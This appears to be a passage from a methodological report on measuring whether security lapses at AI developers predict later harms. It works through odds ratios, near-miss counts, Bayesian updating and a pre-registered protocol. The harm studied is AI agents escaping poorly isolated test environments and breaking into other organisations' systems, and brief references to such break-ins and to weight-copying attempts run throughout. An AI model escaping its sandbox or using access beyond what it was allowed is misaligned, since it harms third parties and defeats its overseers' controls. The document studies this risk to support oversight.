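If harm is rare, assessing every company for years is wasteful. A case-control study starts with companies that were harmed and compares how many had an earlier lapse with the number among similar companies that were not harmed. *Are You at Risk?*, by Thonnard, Bilge and colleagues, used this method to compare 3,183 organisations that received targeted email attacks with 15,915 that had received only ordinary malicious software. It found that larger organisations and those in certain industries were at higher risk. The outcome was receiving an attack, whether or not it worked, so the study measures how valuable an organisation is as a target, not how good its security is.

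The result of such a study is an odds ratio. Suppose six of eight victims had a lapse, as did 12 of 32 similar non-victims:

| | Had the lapse | Did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victims | 6 | 2 |
| Non-victims | 12 | 20 |

The odds ratio is (6 × 20) ÷ (2 × 12) = 5, which is large. But the formula that Thonnard and colleagues use gives a plausible range of 0.9 to 29 for the true figure. Adding more non-victims would hardly narrow that range. Even with an unlimited number, and the same share having the lapse, it would be about 1 to 25, because only two victims didn't have the lapse.

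Finding 32 non-victims would be difficult anyway, because fewer than 32 companies resemble OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and several of the closest matches have had incidents too. The researcher would also need to know whether each non-victim had the lapse on the date its matched victim was harmed, which again requires dated audits. A case-control study can't show how likely harm is either, because the researcher decides how many victims to include.

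### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but didn't, such as a blocked attempt to copy weights. Near misses are more common than harms, so a study could collect 54 of them much sooner. For example, a researcher could have recorded one when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet, well before the attack on Hugging Face.

Counts of near misses can be misleading because good security produces more of them. Suppose intruders make 100 attempts at each of two developers. The strong one blocks and records 99, and the weak one blocks and records 60. A count of near misses would make the strong developer look worse, although only one attempt succeeded there, compared with 40 at the weak one. The share of attempts that succeed is a better measure, but calculating it requires knowing the total number of attempts.

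Planted tests avoid this problem because the tester knows the number of attempts, but they measure only the control itself. Using near misses in place of harms still requires evidence that developers with more near misses of a particular kind later suffer more harm. Developers would also need to agree on what counts as a near miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent" and says that finding patterns across incidents requires common categories and a common reporting system.

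### Starting from other industries

A Bayesian estimate starts with a belief based on earlier evidence and updates it as incidents occur. This method suits the study of AI developers because evidence from other companies, although indirect, is much better than none. Its weakness is that the estimate depends on how well that evidence applies to AI developers.

Suppose that someone who has read the studies of insurance claims and company fraud thinks there is a 30% chance that lapses at AI developers make no difference to the risk of later misuse, a 40% chance that they double it and a 30% chance that they quadruple it. The numbers and incidents in this example are invented.

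As before, half of the developer-years are at weak developers. If lapses make no difference, the chance that an incident is at a weak developer is 1/2. If they double the risk, it is 2/3, and if they quadruple it, 4/5. To update the starting chance of each possibility, we multiply it by the probability of what happened if that possibility is true, then scale the results so that they add up to 100%.

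If the first incident is at a weak developer, the three products are 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.150, 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.267 and 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.240, which add up to 0.657. Dividing each by 0.657 gives 23%, 41% and 37%. The chance of a link rises from 70% to 77%, so one incident should change the belief only a little.

| What happened | No difference | Doubled risk | Quadrupled risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 30% | 40% | 30% |
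| 1 incident, at a weak developer | 23% | 41% | 37% |
| 8 incidents, 6 at weak developers | 14% | 47% | 38% |
| 8 incidents, 4 at weak developers | 50% | 42% | 8% |

Six incidents out of eight would not be statistically significant at the 5% level, but they would raise the estimated probability of a link from 70% to 86%. An even split would lower it to 50% and nearly rule out a quadrupled risk. So although eight incidents don't prove a link, they can be useful to a board or an insurer that has to decide now.

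A sceptic might expect a weaker link among the leading developers, since they probably all have good outside ratings. If the sceptic started with a 70% chance of no link and gave the other two possibilities 20% and 10%, six incidents out of eight would raise the chance of a link from 30% to 52%. The two readers would still disagree, so a Bayesian study should choose several starting points before anyone sees the data and publish its results for each.

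### A protocol fixed in advance

With so few incidents, a researcher who chose the rules for classifying them after seeing the data could get almost any result. Reclassifying two of eight incidents might be enough to change the finding. Health researchers have the same problem. A checklist from the Cochrane review group, reprinted in *Effectiveness of brief interventions*, covers whether researchers specified the expected effect in advance, whether they reported outcomes selectively, and whether the change under study could have affected data collection, as better logging would.

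The protocol below examines whether one lapse, poorly isolated test environments, predicts one harm, break-ins at other organisations by a developer's own agents. This harm seems to be the most common serious one, and the lapse is easy to test.

The researcher lists ten developers before the study starts. Any developer that refuses to take part stays on the list, and the researcher publishes the results both with refusers counted as weak and with them left out.

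In one design, an independent auditor runs the same test at each developer every January, measuring the share of supposedly isolated environments from which a program can contact an outside address. A separate panel decides which incidents count as misuse, without seeing the auditor's results.

Each year, the researcher ranks the developers by the capability of their best model and pairs them in order, first with second, third with fourth, and so on. The developer with the worse isolation in each pair counts as weak for that year. This makes the groups equal in size, compares developers in the same year and removes much of the confounding by capability. The method fails if both developers in a pair have equally good isolation, so the protocol should set a minimum difference in isolation and drop pairs that fall below it.

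An incident counts if an agent gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system between that January's test and the next. Its date is the start of the break-in, not its disclosure. Several break-ins caused by one mistake count as one incident, and break-ins caused by a supplier's mistake that affects developers in both groups don't count. The panel waits a year before closing its list because some incidents take months to find.

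The study stops at 20 incidents, regardless of the early results. At 1.5 incidents a year, this would take about 13 years. At four a year, counting one for each developer that disclosed such break-ins in 2026, it would take five years.

The protocol also states what each result will mean:

| Incidents at weak developers, out of 20 | Conclusion | Chance if isolation makes no difference | Chance if poor isolation doubles the risk |
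| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 or fewer | Evidence against a doubled risk | 59% | 9% |
| 11 to 14 | Inconclusive | 39% | 61% |
| 15 or more | Evidence for a link | 2% | 30% |

If poor isolation doubled the risk, the study would most likely be inconclusive. That would be disappointing after five years' work, but it is better to know this at the start than to lower the threshold later. The result should also go into a Bayesian estimate. For example, exactly ten incidents out of 20 would lower the first reader's belief in a link from 70% to about 30%.

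Ten or fewer would be evidence against a large link but not against a small one, because the study would produce that result more than 40% of the time if poor isolation raised the risk by a fifth.
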